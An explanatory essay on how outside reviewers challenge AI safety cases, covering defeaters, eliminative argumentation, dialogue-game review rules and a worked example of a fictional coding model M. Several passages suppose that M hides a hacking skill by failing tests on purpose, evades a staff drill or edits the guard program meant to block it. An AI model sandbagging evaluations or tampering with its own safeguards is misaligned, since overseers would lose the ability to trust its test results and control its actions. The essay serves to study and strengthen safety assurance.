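# External review of AI safety cases as an iterative exchange

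## What is an AI safety case, and why have outsiders review it?

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why people can consider a system safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and since 2024 AI companies and government researchers have been adapting the method to the most capable AI models. The company that builds the AI system (the developer) normally writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Reviewers then examine the case, and the people making the decision, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator, read it along with the reviewers' findings.

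### Parts and notation

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. Arguments break the objectives down into smaller claims, and evidence supports those claims. The scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds: which version of the system, who has access to it, and for how long. Readers are meant to presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A safety case must therefore explain why the results show that the risk is acceptable, so a list of every test the developer ran and every standard it followed is not enough.

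Authors often draw the argument as a tree, with the top-level claim, the single conclusion the whole case is meant to establish, at the root. One common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, from the safety consultancy Adelard. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false (such as "Unit testing is complete"), an argument describes the approach to supporting it, and evidence refers to a report or a body of data. The other, Goal Structuring Notation, was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. It has much the same structure but calls claims goals, arguments strategies, and evidence solutions, and it adds symbols for context and assumptions. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, maintains its rules, and the club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that documenting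 an argument in the notation does not make it true.

### From reactors to AI models

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators of dangerous industries had mostly written detailed design rules, and operators demonstrated safety by following them. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave operators little reason to study the dangers of their own installations, and regulators began to ask operators to argue that their installations were safe instead. Offshore oil and gas, aviation and the railways took up the practice. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that a European rail standard and the main safety standard for car electronics now require a safety case, and certifiers of medical devices increasingly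 ask for one.

*Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), set out an early framework for AI safety cases. In the same year the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases, using a definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. AISI said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and proposed sketches of the arguments and evidence such a case would need. Buhl and colleagues then set out how companies and regulators could use safety cases to make decisions.

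Some safety engineers think that AI safety cases leave out parts of the argument that safety cases in other fields include. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests turned up nothing bad. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing is one step among many. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) likewise want the argument to cover the whole system, not just the model.

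The objection applies most strongly to the inability argument, in which the developer claims that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill. The developer decides which skills would be dangerous and at what level, tests the model for them, and argues that it falls below those levels. If the model does have the skill, the framework of Clymer and colleagues lets the developer argue instead that outside controls would stop the model from doing harm, that the model is trustworthy, or that other AI systems have judged it safe. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, since developers already had tests for it, and expected the argument to fail as models improved. The argument also depends on the tests measuring the model's full ability, which they would not do if the model adapted its behaviour to pass them.

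### A worked example: model M

Take a fictional model, M, that writes and runs code inside the company that built it. Its developer produces the following small safety case.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | M cannot cause a loss above $1 billion in this use |
| First sub-claim | M lacks the skill needed to cause such a loss |
| Evidence for the first sub-claim | M failed all 40 simulated attacks on a copy of the company's network |
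| Second sub-claim | Staff would catch an attempt in time |
| Evidence for the second sub-claim | In a drill, staff noticed a staged attack and shut M down within three hours |

The first sub-claim is an inability argument, and the second relies on control. The words "in this use" limit the case to M's use inside the company, so it would not carry over to a public release. The billion-dollar limit and the shutdown drill resemble a hypothetical example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), where the developer has seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline.

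Either sub-claim, if it were certain, would be enough to establish the top-level claim. The developer offers both because tests and drills can mislead. Suppose each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both occur is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But a model good enough to hide its skill during the tests might also be good enough to hide an attack from the staff. In the worst case, the second safeguard fails whenever the first does, and the chance that both fail is 5%, the same as without the drill. The table has no evidence on whether the failures are independent, and a reader who checked only the two pieces of evidence would miss that gap.

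### Why authors misjudge their own case

The people who wrote M's safety case are badly placed to find that gap. Barrett and colleagues treat writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the author sets out to show that the system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. Even an honest author can then show confirmation bias, seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. For example, an engineer who expects M to be poor at hacking may pick attack tasks that happen not to draw out the skill, watch M fail them, and stop looking.

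Confirmation bias in safety cases is a familiar problem in older industries. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is an early and much-cited critique, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the faults Leveson found in the practice. Hobbs cites research that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of researchers' views, raises the same concern for AI, that framing the task as "building an argument for safety" may itself encourage motivated reasoning. But in the same collection, Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote the framework, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by the researchers who write them.

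Slight overconfidence in each part of a safety case can compound into a large error about the whole. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. If every component had been overrated by about four points, so that the true figure was 95%, confidence in the whole would drop to about 70%. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument has no back-up lines, so it does not apply to every safety case.

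Commercial pressure has a similar effect. A delayed release costs the developer money, and Buhl and colleagues observe that developers also have a commercial interest in widening a safety case's scope, since a wider scope permits more uses. It is hard to say how much this distorts safety cases in practice. Barrett and colleagues estimate a 66% chance that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure, but the estimate deserves little weight because it came from fifty simulated experts, all copies of one small language model.

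Colleagues also share blind spots. A second reader inside the company will catch slips but is less likely to question an assumption that everyone there holds. If all of M's developers imagine an attack as a sudden burst of activity, nobody will think to stage a slow one for the drill.

### What an outsider adds and lacks

An external reviewer, a person or body outside the developer, has no product to defend and did not choose the tests. Barrett and colleagues recount an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is one practitioner's account. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

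Barrett and colleagues compare the arrangement to a court, where the developer argues for safety as hard as it can, the challengers argue against, and the opposite biases largely cancel. That seems too hopeful as a general rule, because biases cancel only when the two sides are about equally strong. A reviewer has a document and a few weeks, while the developer's team has worked with the model for months. Buhl and colleagues see the same trade-off even within a company, where more independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, may have less time and hands-on knowledge than the safety team.

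The value of an outside review depends largely on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, was based only on the AI company Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, though it made no cuts. METR saw far more for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

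Outside review is better than taking the developer's word. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it brings in outsiders because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Instead, it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It asks that they have expertise in how evaluations go wrong and hold no equity in the company.

### One reading or several rounds

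In a single-pass review, the reviewers read a finished safety case once and write their report. In a dialectic review, they raise challenges, the developer answers or revises the case, and the reviewers judge the response, repeating this as needed. Suppose a reviewer of M's case asks whether the staff knew the date of the drill. Safety engineers call such a specific reason for doubt a defeater. After a single-pass review, readers of the published report can't tell whether the problem is fatal to the case or trivial. In a dialectic review, the developer has to reply. If the staff did know, the developer can run an unannounced drill or weaken the sub-claim, and the reviewer then decides whether the change resolves the doubt.

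The GSN standard recommends a dialectic approach, and its 2021 version added symbols for drawing challenges into the tree. Barrett and colleagues propose that the people who wrote a safety case challenge it first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then third parties. The writers revise the case after each stage. Nuclear regulators often do something similar, commenting on early drafts well before they have to rule on a licence.

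Reviewing a safety case over several rounds takes time, and a reviewer who has spent months helping to repair an argument may come to share the developer's hopes for it. A single review is quicker and keeps the reviewer's judgement separate from negotiation. But it doesn't require the developer to respond or give the reviewer a chance to find out that an objection was mistaken. These are serious omissions because the main weakness of a safety case is one-sided reasoning.

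### Who writes and reviews safety cases in late 2026

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that argue claim by claim how much risk its models pose. These are effectively safety cases, though it doesn't call them that. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR has reviewed these reports since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders have also reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Sometimes the outsider writes the assessment itself, as METR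 did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

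## What makes a challenge structured?

A structured challenge is a recorded defeater that names the part of the safety case it attacks, its grounds and what would answer it. Suppose a reviewer writes that M could not install software during the hacking tests but can install it in daily work, so its 40 failures do not show what it could do with its usual tools. This comment disputes one step in the argument and gives a reason, and the developer can see that it needs to repeat the tests with those tools. If the reviewer had written only "The hacking tests are not convincing," the developer could have run more tests or written a longer explanation, and the reviewer could still have repeated the complaint.

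The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) advises reviewers to be as specific as possible, because "lack of coverage" is more useful to an author than "insufficient argument". But reviewers often sense a fault before they can describe it, and a strict form might lead them to keep quiet. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) let a reviewer attach a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of a case. Someone must later dismiss the doubt or refine it into a specific defeater, and until then the claim it affects counts as unsupported.

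### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

A defeater can attack an argument's conclusion, its evidence, or the inference from one to the other. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) distinguishes these three kinds using the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". A rebutting defeater gives a reason the conclusion is false, such as that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater gives a reason the evidence is wrong, such as that Tweety is really a bat. An undercutting defeater gives a reason the conclusion doesn't follow even though the evidence is true, such as that Tweety might be a chick of a species that flies.

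Here is one defeater of each type against the first sub-claim about M, that it lacks the skill to cause a billion-dollar loss. Goodenough and colleagues begin undermining defeaters with "But" and the others with "Unless". This makes the defeaters easier to read on a diagram.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example against M |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Unless M took over the copied network's payment system when an engineer gave it a week to try |
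| Undermining | The evidence | But the copied network crashed during 12 of the 40 attacks, and the log counted those as failures |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Unless M failed only because it lacked software that it can install in daily work |

Each challenge calls for a different reply. If M really did take over the payment system, repeating the tests won't save the sub-claim, so the developer has to change M, restrict it or drop the sub-claim. The developer can deal with the crashes by rerunning those 12 attacks. But rerunning the same 40 attacks wouldn't address the missing software, because nobody disputes that M failed them.

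Undermining is easy to confuse with undercutting. For example, asking whether staff knew the date of the shutdown drill raises an undercutting defeater. The evidence is sound, because the drill took place and staff shut M down within three hours, but it may not show that they would catch an attack they were not expecting. The terms are also unsettled, and SCSC acknowledges that its standard uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" in two different ways and promises to fix this in the next version. A reviewer should therefore write out what the challenge attacks instead of relying on the label.

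### Confidence by removing doubts

The three kinds of defeater are part of a method called eliminative argumentation. Its central idea, which goes back to Francis Bacon, is that people are justified in believing a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated the reasons to doubt it. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only once someone has said which doubt it removes.

Goodenough and colleagues write confidence as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i the number eliminated. In their example, a manufacturer claims that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues identify six specific doubts about this evidence, including that the reviewers might have looked at an old design and that there might have been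 too few trials. They treat four as eliminated, which leaves the doubts that the users or the conditions of use might have been untypical. Confidence is therefore 4|6, which is not a probability of two-thirds.

The number is of little use for comparing safety cases, because trivial and fatal doubts count equally and an author could improve it by listing doubts that are easy to dismiss. Goodenough and colleagues themselves care less about the total than about which doubts remain.

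Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a way to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. A measure devised by the statistician I. J. Good compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose that a skilled M would succeed in one attack in ten, independently each time. The chance of 40 failures in a row would then be 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. If an unskilled M would always fail, the result is about 68 times more likely without the skill than with it, which strongly supports the sub-claim. But a skilled M might recognise the tests and fail on purpose. In that case 40 failures are equally likely with or without the skill, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the test results give no support. Bloomfield and colleagues do not require numbers in the formula, since the comparison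 is useful even when the probabilities are guesses.

Some testimony from industry suggests that searching for doubts helps. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used the eliminative method for a certification in 2018. The assurance cases (the general name for safety cases and their relatives) it had prepared for the product in six earlier years had all satisfied the auditors, but the company thinks the new method makes the case more honest. This is a vendor's opinion of its own work, though it suggests that a safety case can satisfy auditors and still leave doubts unexamined.

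### Kelly's steps for reviewing an argument

A reviewer has to find the argument before challenging it. SCSC reports that reviewers too often have to extract it from the documents, and then spend whole rounds of comments on presentation. In 2007 Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, proposed a four-step review of arguments, which SCSC has adopted in its standard. Each step is harder than the last, and a reviewer who cannot complete one may as well stop there.

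The reviewer begins by identifying the argument's claims, the reasoning that connects them, the assumptions, the context and the evidence. This catches superficial arguments, which have the right format but contain no real claims. For M's case, the reviewer would need to establish that the developer offers its two sub-claims as alternatives, because the table does not show this.

Next, the reviewer checks the form of the case, looking for circular arguments, unsupported claims, evidence with no clear purpose, and unconnected fragments. M's case passes because each sub-claim has some evidence under it. Software can do part of this work. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, propose rewriting the text of each box in formal logic so that a program can search for known fallacies. One is to conclude that a system is safe because each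 of its parts is safe, with no claim about how the parts interact. Another is to assume that a new system is safe because it resembles an old one, a mistake that they say may have led to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

Kelly's third step is to ask whether the author has expressed enough for a reader to follow the argument. This helps the reviewer find undefined terms, missing context and unstated reasoning. M's second sub-claim is that staff would catch an attempt "in time", which means little until the developer says how fast an attack could cause a billion-dollar loss. The three-hour shutdown in the drill was too slow if the answer is two hours, but leaves plenty of time if it is two weeks. The reviewer should get an answer before criticising the argument, since reasoning that looks weak may only be poorly worded.

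Criticism comes last. SCSC lists six qualities to check at this step, and most of them turn up a problem with M:

- Coverage: all 40 attacks were on the company's own network, but M could also plant a flaw in code that the company sells.
- Dependency: the case has no evidence that its two safeguards are independent.
- Definition: the words "in this use" could be so narrow that the claim no longer helps anyone decide anything. SCSC's example is a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".
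- Directness: if the developer argued that M is safe because a careful team built it, that would be indirect evidence about M itself.
- Relevance: the developer may have run the tests on an earlier version of M.
- Robustness: the case may depend on the three-hour shutdown so closely that one slow employee would undo it.

SCSC adds an audit of the evidence to these steps. The reviewer opens the logs, checks that they support the case's claims, and asks who produced them and how many mistakes they contain. This audit would reveal the 12 crashed attacks. The reviewer must also consider facts that the safety case leaves out, such as the engineer's week-long experiment. SCSC describes this as one of the hardest tasks, because only someone who knows the field well will notice that something is missing.

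### Marking challenges on the diagram

Version 3 of Goal Structuring Notation lets a reviewer draw a challenge as a dashed line with an open arrowhead. The line runs from a claim or a piece of evidence to any box in the diagram or any link between boxes. A cross over a box or link marks it as defeated. If the challenge starts from a claim, it is incomplete until that claim has its own argument and evidence. The developer can then draw a challenge to the reviewer's objection, and if it succeeds, the cross moves from the original target to that objection.

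The reviewer has to choose carefully which part of the diagram to challenge. SCSC warns that people tend to challenge valid evidence when the fault is in what the author infers from it. The challenge about M's missing software should therefore point to the link between the test results and the sub-claim, not to the results themselves. The possibility that M's two safeguards fail together takes more work to raise, because the notation treats the step from several supporting claims to the claim above them as a single unit. The reviewer first has to add a box that spells out the reasoning ("either safeguard is enough, and they fail independently"), which includes an assumption M's developer never wrote down. The reviewer can then challenge that box.

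SCSC lets experts judge how far a defeat spreads. In one of its examples, a claim loses one of its three supports and still holds, but with less support. Bloomfield and colleagues have a stricter rule for Clarissa, a software tool for drawing and checking assurance cases. An open or successful challenge makes the claim it affects "unsupported", and normally every claim above it as well. If M's developer had not marked the sub-claims as alternatives, one open doubt about the hacking tests would leave the top-level claim unsupported, however good the drill was. The strict rule makes a challenge hard to overlook, but it does not measure how much damage the challenge does. A sensible compromise is to apply the strict rule by default and have anyone who overrides it record why, as SCSC suggests for its own approach.

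Robin Bloomfield and Chozos wrote guides in 2020 to Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the other common notation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how an outside team applied them to a safety case by Google DeepMind. Following the guidance, the team checked the top-level claim for a stated purpose, a defined safety property, a description of the system and its surroundings, and a period of validity. It also checked that the argument followed the rules of CAE and was logically valid. Two members then each took one branch of the argument, reviewed every element, and criticised each other's work. They recorded their doubts as a list of defeaters and marked these on the developer's argument.

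### The challenge record

A diagram can show which part of the argument a challenge targets, but little else. Reviewers also need a written record so that the developer knows how to respond and later readers know what happened. Seven fields are enough for this record. The example below is for the challenge about M's missing software.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The step from "M failed all 40 simulated attacks" to "M lacks the skill needed to cause such a loss" |
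| Kind | Undercutting |
| Grounds | The test settings barred M from installing software; the settings for its daily work allow it |
| Severity | High: if M has the skill, only the staff stand between it and the loss |
| What would answer it | M fails the same 40 attacks with its everyday permissions, or the developer removes those permissions from its daily work |
| Owner | The head of security testing replies; the reviewer who raised the challenge judges the reply |
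| Status | Open |

The severity of a challenge depends on the rest of the argument. If M does have the skill and the two safeguards are independent, the chance that both sub-claims are false rises from the earlier 0.25% to 5%. If the second safeguard fails whenever the first does, no protection remains. A reviewer therefore cannot judge how severe this challenge is without knowing whether the two safeguards are independent.

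Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers decide which defeaters to tackle first by considering how much each would reduce confidence in the top-level claim, how badly it would damage the logic, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. The question about the date of M's drill would rank near the top because the doubt it raises might well be correct, it would weaken the second sub-claim, and a single email could settle it.

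The reviewer should fill in "what would answer it" before seeing the reply. Otherwise the developer may offer whatever evidence it already has, and the reviewer may keep raising the standard. The reviewer can correct the entry later, but the record will show the change. A reply also has to engage with the grounds for the challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that answering "this claim is false" with "no, it is not false" only leads back to the original claim. The developer might instead show that M had the same permissions in both settings.

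Bloomfield and colleagues offer useful terms for the status field. A defeater is sustained if investigation confirms it, refuted if investigation shows it to be false, and addressed if the developer has changed the case so that it no longer applies. Refuted and addressed challenges are both closed, but the original case was wrong only if the challenge had to be addressed. Someone who later reads only that a challenge is "closed" cannot tell which happened. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend keeping old defeaters in the file, which may also save a future reviewer from raising the same doubt again.

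### When reviewers build a case of their own

Challenges made one at a time can miss a danger that runs through several parts of an argument. To address this, reviewers can write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is unsafe or has not been shown to be safe. Three of the doubts about M are that the tests covered only the company's own network, that M writes code the company may sell, and that the drill involved an attack staff could see within hours. A counter-case could combine these into one route to harm, in which M plants a flaw in a product and nobody notices for months. The developer could answer each doubt separately, with a few more tests and another drill, and never consider this route.

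A counter-case arguing that M has not been shown to be safe only needs to establish that the gap exists, while one arguing that M is unsafe also needs evidence that M could plant such a flaw and that the flaw could cost a billion dollars. The weaker conclusion is enough to withhold approval, since the burden of proof is on the developer. The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case waited until late in the process to work on counter-cases, then brainstormed alternatives and developed the three most promising.

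Assessors can also write a case in favour of safety and use it as a yardstick. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, did this with documents that a reactor's designers had submitted to the US nuclear regulator. The protection system must shut down, or "trip", the reactor in an emergency. Gao and colleagues asked what an experienced assessor would want to be sure of and chose the claim that the system's interactions with its surroundings would not degrade the trip. They narrowed the claim to failures in the equipment that feeds signals to the system, then worked out what evidence would support it.

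An applicant would be unlikely to make that claim. It spans both branches of the usual safety argument, one showing that the requirements are right and the other that the product meets them, so it can reveal whether the branches connect properly. An assessor of M could similarly try to support the claim that M's ability to hide its skill does not weaken the staff's ability to detect an attack. Neither of the developer's sub-claims covers this, and the attempt would show the assessor that evidence on independence is missing.

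Gao and colleagues also break the handling of random failures into three claims: that the designers have identified the failures, characterised them and addressed them. They use the Fukushima disaster to explain why characterising failures matters. The operators knew about tsunamis and had a seawall, but underestimated how high the water could rise, and the waves reached 13 to 14 metres. An assessor who asked only whether the plant had considered tsunamis would have received a satisfactory answer. M's developer likewise considered attacks, but staged only a fast one.

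Writing a second case takes time, and Gao and colleagues suggest writing several small ones on particular concerns instead of one large one. Their evidence is one case study, which they discussed with one expert assessor. They did not compare assessors who wrote their own case with assessors who did not. A reviewer can grow attached to a counter-case, just as a developer can to a safety case, so counter-cases need challenging too.

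### Do the doubts ever run out?

Assurance 2.0, a stricter approach to safety cases, requires "indefeasible confidence" before this process can end. People must be confident that the top-level claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change their minds. The 2026 review of Google DeepMind's case used the same standard, expressed in terms of credible doubts.

This looks impossible for AI. Any argument from evidence is open to new undercutting defeaters, and AI systems give rise to more of them than most machines do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that engineers do not have strong knowledge of how a machine-learning system will operate in a particular instance. General-purpose models are harder still, because their makers don't know where others will use them, so they cannot easily list the hazards. Someone can always ask whether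 M would behave differently with a new tool, with a differently worded instruction, or when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it.

A challenge is structured in part because the standard covers only credible doubts that could change the conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues accept that doubts are endless in principle, but say that in practice people stop when further argument would add no confidence. SCSC similarly tells reviewers to use undercutting with judgement, so that they do not demand a logical proof. On this reading, a reviewer who wonders whether M might behave differently on a particular day of the week has to give some reason to think so.

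A serious doubt may remain unanswered even after idle ones are ruled out. Assurance 2.0 allows people to accept it as a residual doubt if they judge the risk insignificant and explain why. In Clarissa, an accepted doubt counts as false, so the claims above it can count as true. The logic of the finished case therefore treats accepted and disproved doubts the same way. To preserve the difference, the record has to include who accepted the doubt, on what grounds and for how long.

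Small accepted doubts also add up, as does slight overconfidence in each part of a case. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

Accepting residual doubts therefore works for minor matters, such as a small gap in the test logs. It doesn't work for the possibility that M failed its tests on purpose. That doubt is credible, and it is significant because it would remove the support for the first sub-claim. If the developer cannot resolve the doubt, it can still change the system so that the safety case no longer depends on the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers who cannot be sure of one component add another to compensate, such as a guard that checks the first while it runs. M's developer could put a simple, well-understood program between M and the payment system to block any large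 transfer. Reviewers would still have to ask about other routes to a billion-dollar loss, but for this one they could examine the program instead of guessing whether M failed its tests on purpose.

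## How does the exchange of challenges and replies proceed, and what ends it?

A review of a real safety case produces dozens of challenges, and the replies prompt more. The two sides therefore need to agree on who may do what, which answers count and when to stop. Philosophers have studied such rules since the 1970s as dialogue games, which set out the moves each participant may make, their order, and what each move commits the participant to. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, proposed using these games to review safety cases. They wrote that a review needs one person to defend the argument and another to attack it, and that too often nobody attacks. They cited a British defence standard's instruction that engineers challenge a safety case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute" it.

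### Questions and objections

Yuan, Kelly and Xu (2015), in *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, studied five existing dialogue models and then built a new one for reviewing safety arguments. Their model combines persuasion dialogue, in which people try to settle a difference of opinion, with information-seeking dialogue, in which one person tries to learn something that the other knows.

Reviewing an argument takes both questions and attacks, because much of the work happens before anyone disagrees. A reviewer who asks whether M's staff knew the date of the shutdown drill is not yet disputing anything. If the rules allowed only attacks, the reviewer would have to allege that the staff knew and the developer would have to deny it, perhaps before either had checked. If the rules allowed only questions, the reviewer could learn that the staff knew but could not contest the claim that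 the staff would catch a real attack. A question can also turn into a dispute when the reviewer doubts the source of the answer.

In a typical persuasion game, a participant can state a claim, ask for its grounds, give grounds, offer a counter-argument, concede a point or withdraw an earlier statement. Information-seeking adds plain questions and answers. The developer opens M's review with the claim that staff would catch an attack in time. The reviewer asks why, and the developer gives the drill as grounds. The reviewer can then concede that the drill took place but argue that it proves little, since a real attack would not be scheduled in advance. After that concession, neither side has to argue again about whether the drill took place.

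Each participant has a commitment store, a record of the statements it has made or accepted. If the developer states that the staff did not know the date of the drill, that statement goes into its store. If the reviewer later finds the drill in the staff calendar, the developer must withdraw the statement or explain the entry. A commitment need not be a belief, so the developer has to defend a statement while it stays on the record, even if one of its engineers privately doubts it. The rules can also discourage unproductive moves, such as begging the question or attacking a claim that the other side never made.

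Yuan and Kelly wanted software to record the history of the dialogue and the commitments, so that the record could serve as evidence. Yuan and colleagues then built a prototype review tool around their model and improved it over several versions. Their evaluations with users suggested that the approach was useful, though this is only modest support. Showing that the rules improve reviews would require giving safety cases with known faults to two groups, one using the tool and one writing ordinary comments, and counting the faults each group found. The method was slow to spread. In 2021 Chinneck and Oakshott, in *Six Honest Serving Men for Today (Dialectic Argumentation for Assurance Cases)*, were still trying to make it better known among safety engineers, although the Safety-Critical Systems Club had a working group on it by then.

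Yuan and Kelly list ten common patterns of safety argument, each with critical questions that expose its usual weak points. These give a reviewer specific things to ask, which the rules of dialogue do not. When an argument relies on tests under working conditions, the reviewer should ask how closely the tests match real use, whether there were enough of them, and whether the testers carried them out properly. Those questions would lead a reviewer of M to the missing software and the 12 crashed attacks. When several pieces of evidence support one claim, the reviewer should ask whether they are independent, which would lead to the gap in the argument about M's two safeguards.

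Some critical questions are much easier to ask than to answer. One common argument holds that a system is safe because its makers have dealt with every hazard they identified, and the obvious question is whether they identified them all. Yuan and Kelly give the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in 1993. Because braking in the air is dangerous, a safety feature disabled the brakes unless both main wheels were on the ground. Crosswinds tilted the aircraft, it touched down on one wheel, and the brakes did not respond for about nine seconds. It ran off the runway and caught fire. A reviewer could have asked whether the list of hazards was complete without thinking of a tilted landing.

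### Insiders first, then outsiders

The order in which people challenge a case affects what they find. In the three stages described by Barrett et al., the case's writers challenge it first, then their colleagues, then outsiders. Before anyone writes anything, the company puts together a team with varied backgrounds. For a case about cyberattacks, the team should include at least security experts, safety engineers and people who know frontier AI.

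The authors then meet regularly to attack their own argument. They can hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine the safety case has failed and ask what most likely went wrong. They can also have a language model search for defeaters, or work through a checklist. With the checklist from Barrett and colleagues, they check, among other things, whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. For example, "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives an attacker, might have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the claims below it, in which case those claims would not support the conclusion.

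The colleagues who challenge the case after its authors have done so should know its subject well. The outsiders may be evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, and some might take part through a bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find.

Bringing in outsiders last saves their limited time for faults that insiders are unlikely to see. The drawback is that outsiders get a polished case and rehearsed answers, so they also need the log of earlier challenges. For example, if M's own engineers wondered whether M might fail tests on purpose and dismissed the idea in an afternoon, the outsiders should know that.

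Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater only restores people's earlier confidence or raises it further. The answer probably depends on the reply. If M fails its 40 attacks again with everyday permissions, everyone has learned something about M and may reasonably be more confident than at the start. If the developer only explains what "in time" means, nobody has learned anything about how fast staff respond. A serious fault can also leave people less confident even after the developer repairs it, because it shows the safety case's authors missed something important and may have missed more.

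### Three rounds on model M

A developer can reply to a challenge in four ways, and each leaves the reviewer with something different to check.

| Reply | What changes | What the reviewer checks next |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | The wording | Whether the clearer claim still follows from the evidence |
| Supply evidence | The support for the claim | Whether the new evidence meets the grounds of the challenge |
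| Narrow the claim | What the case covers | Whether the company will keep to the narrower use |
| Concede and change the system | The system, and then the argument | Whether the change works and what else it affects |

Developers have a reason to prefer the quickest reply, since clarifying takes an hour while changing a system may take months. A careful explanation of why the tests were reasonable can look like an answer to a challenge that called for new tests. The following review of M's safety case includes all four kinds of reply.

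In the first round, the reviewer raises two challenges: "in time" is undefined, and the test settings barred M from installing software. The developer clarifies that "in time" means before the loss passes $1 billion, which the company's payment limits would prevent for at least two days. The three-hour shutdown now seems well within that time. But the two-day figure is a new commitment, so the reviewer asks to see the payment limits before accepting it. The developer answers the second challenge with evidence by repeating the 40 attacks with M's everyday permissions, and M fails them all again.

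In the second round, the reviewer reads the logs of the new tests and objects that each attack stopped after an hour, although M's daily jobs run overnight. The reviewer could not have raised this challenge to the developer's reply in the first round, because the tests had not yet taken place. The reviewer also points out that every attack was on the company's own network, while M writes code that the company may sell. The developer responds by narrowing the claim so that "in this use" means writing internal tools, and the company will need a separate safety case before it puts M's code into products. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer helps a board decide whether to use M's code in products. It also helps only if the company follows it, so the reviewer asks which release rule keeps M's code out of products.

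For the third round, the developer lets the attacks run overnight, and M gets into the copied payment system in 3 of the 40. The developer concedes that M has the skill, installs a simple guard program that blocks large transfers, and replaces the first sub-claim with one about the guard. The reviewer notices that M still writes internal tools after the second round and that the guard is one, so M might be able to edit it. The developer moves the guard to a machine that M can't reach, and the reviewer tests the separation.

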